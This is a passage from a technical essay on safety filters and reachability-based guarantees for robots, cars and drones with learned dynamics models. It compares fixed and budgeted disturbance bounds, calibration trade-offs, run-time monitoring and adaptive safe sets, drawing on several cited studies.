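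The proof holds for disturbances of size w up to 0.25. In one set of simulations, the disturbance always opposed the car's thrust at full size, and every car still reached the top as long as w was below 0.5. In the other set, the disturbance took a random value between −w and w at each step. The longest time any car took was the same for every w, because random pushes in both directions cancel out.

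The gap between 0.25 and 0.5 is partly an artefact of how the sets are computed. Julian and Kochenderfer note that using smaller state-space cells could narrow it. The simulations also don't prove that 0.49 is safe, since they covered only one opposing pattern from a finite number of starting points.

These results support the defenders when disturbances are random. But a learned model could plausibly produce the opposing pattern. If the real engine delivers 40% less thrust than the model predicts, the car falls short by 0.4 whenever it drives forwards or backwards. The error then opposes the car at every step, as in the worst-case simulation. An engineer who tested the controller only with random disturbances would have seen no effect at any level of w. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that verifying a critical system requires firm bounds, because even improbable failures must not occur.

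### What an oversized bound costs

An engineer could avoid exceedances by making w very large, but the analysis may then reject safe behaviour. In the aircraft example by Julian and Kochenderfer, a neural network tells a pilot when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the pilot accelerates at no more than a third of g, the analysis proves that the aircraft never come too close. If the pilot may accelerate at up to half of g, the reachable sets overlap the collision region and the proof fails.

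Seo and Bajcsy measured the cost in both directions on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. The car's position is subject to disturbances of up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction, and its speed is 1 metre per second. Because they knew the true equations, they could compute which states are really unsafe, meaning that the worst disturbance can force a collision whatever the car does. They then classified states with a learned model and disturbance sets of three sizes:

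| Size of the disturbance set | Safe states classified as unsafe | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated size | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated size | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated size | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Doubling the size of the disturbance set removes most of the missed dangers, but leaves the car only about a quarter of the states it could safely use. Size here means a statistical divergence between predictions, so if the disturbance only shifts the mean of a Gaussian prediction, doubling the size allows a shift only 41% larger. A modest safety factor can therefore rule out many safe states when the obstacle is close and the disturbance acts at every step.

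A filter that is too pessimistic isn't necessarily safe either. In a simulated task, Seo and Bajcsy had a robot arm slide one block from another onto a third. Without a filter, one of their controllers succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. Their calibrated filter raised successes to 73% and cut failures to 19%. A version that also allowed for physically implausible outcomes never completed the task and failed in 43% of runs. This may be because a filter has little basis for choosing the least dangerous action when nearly all of them appear to lead to failure.

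*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) limits the total error over a run instead of each individual error. For each state, the method estimates the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure under a fixed fallback controller. The machine can follow its ordinary controller while this estimate is above a chosen budget, and switches to the fallback otherwise. The paper proves that the machine stays safe if the disturbances total less than the budget, however large any single one is.

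In a simulation of a point moving along a line, brief disturbances exceeded the per-step bounds of two conventional filters, and both allowed collisions. The filter with a budget avoided them in the runs shown. In a task where a robot crosses a crowd, conventional filters with small bounds gave too little protection, and those with large bounds kept the robot from making progress. The proof applies to exact values of the smallest harmful total, but the experiments used a neural network's estimates.

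A total budget suits gusts and sudden pushes better than persistent model errors. The resting system with an error of 0.0093 at every step would use up a budget of 0.2 after 22 steps without moving. The weighted sum derived earlier avoids this problem because it gives older errors less weight. An engineer could record the largest value of that sum in each of 59 independent runs and certify the maximum, as with the largest residual per run. The sum measures brief large errors and long series of small ones by their combined effect on the state.

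### Checking the bound while the machine runs

Defenders also suggest comparing every residual with w during operation and switching to a fallback controller when one exceeds it. The fallback might brake, hover or return to a dock. This catches a slowly wearing gearbox, a heavier load or a first visit to a badly modelled region. For example, if the run from 0.75 produces an error of 0.022, the monitor reports it while the state is still about 0.2 below the limit, and the engineer learns about the bump before anyone starts the machine at the bump's tip.

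But the controller can compute a residual only after the step is over. In the run from 0.7, the monitor would report the error only after the state had passed the limit. The check helps only if the fallback can still keep the machine safe when it starts from the state after the large error. The fallback also needs its own disturbance bound, since the error has shown that w is too small.

Switching to the fallback after every error above w can interrupt the machine too often. If 0.1% of errors exceed w and the controller acts ten times per second, the machine switches every 100 seconds on average. An engineer could instead let the machine continue after a small exceedance and switch only when the state approaches the edge of the tube. This avoids switching for errors that leave the state well inside the tube and also catches a build-up of errors that are each below w, but it leaves less time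 to react.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows that a short delay can make a safety filter fail. Such a filter is a program that overrides the ordinary controller when the machine reaches the edge of the states from which it can still avoid failure. In the study, a simulated car drove among obstacles, and its controller could change the steering only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. With a filter that acted at the edge, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe, because the car often crossed the edge between updates. Borquez then made the filter act wherever the car could reach the edge within one update interval, and 67 to 86 runs were safe.

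These failures happened even though the model was exact and every disturbance stayed within its bound. To guard against an error above the bound, the filter would have to act even earlier, by a distance that depends on how large the error can be. Run-time checking therefore doesn't remove the need to limit the size of such errors.

After an alarm, the machine can update its bound instead of stopping. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) simulate a drone whose safe set assumes vertical disturbances of at most 0.3 metres per second squared. A fan then creates disturbances up to about ten times as large near the floor. When the measured disturbance falls outside the expected range, the drone withdraws to a smaller part of its safe set, fits a new bound to its measurements and computes a new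 safe set.

Computing the new set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds from scratch. Most of the waiting time went on collecting data and fitting the bound. For a drone model with ten state variables, an update took 206.6 seconds on average. The wind blew upwards, away from the floor, so exceeding the bound by a large amount was harmless there. A downward wind of the same strength could have moved an uncorrected drone by about 0.76 metres during the 0.71 seconds alone. Sensor noise also made the drone withdraw a few times when the wind hadn't changed.

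With safe sets computed in advance for several bounds, the drone could avoid the wait by picking the one that matches the wind it measures. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Space to Time* why this isn't safe if the wind varies from place to place. Each set is safe only if its bound holds for the rest of the flight, but the drone may be about to enter stronger wind. They instead start from the measured disturbance and assume it will grow as the drone moves, at a rate of at most the disturbance's Lipschitz constant times the drone's greatest speed. Their method also requires a region where the drone can stay safe under the strongest possible wind.

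This lets the drone fly less cautiously in calm air, but the engineer again has to know a Lipschitz constant and a largest disturbance. In the constructed example, the error can change by 50 per unit of distance. At x = 0.75 the state moves only 0.0044 per step, but the allowance for one step is already 50 × 0.0044 = 0.22. A method that allowed for this growth would reject the controller that holds the state at 0.7, and would also be cautious in many places without a bump.

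Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, train one network whose inputs include the road's friction and the size of the disturbances, so the assumed disturbance can change without recomputing safe sets. At each step, the filter compares 129 possible control inputs and applies the one closest to the driver's that passes its safety condition. If none passes, a learned recovery controller takes over. On a full-scale car near the limit of its grip, the filter kept the car's centre of gravity within the track in every session. Sahin and colleagues present this as experimental evidence and don't claim that the network's safe set is certified.

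Changing the filter's setting can't reverse actions it allowed under the old one. Sahin and colleagues warn that a safe set computed with too high a friction estimate can include states from which the car can't recover on a slippery road. If the car is already in such a state when the first large residual appears, it will leave the track even if the filter corrects its friction estimate immediately.
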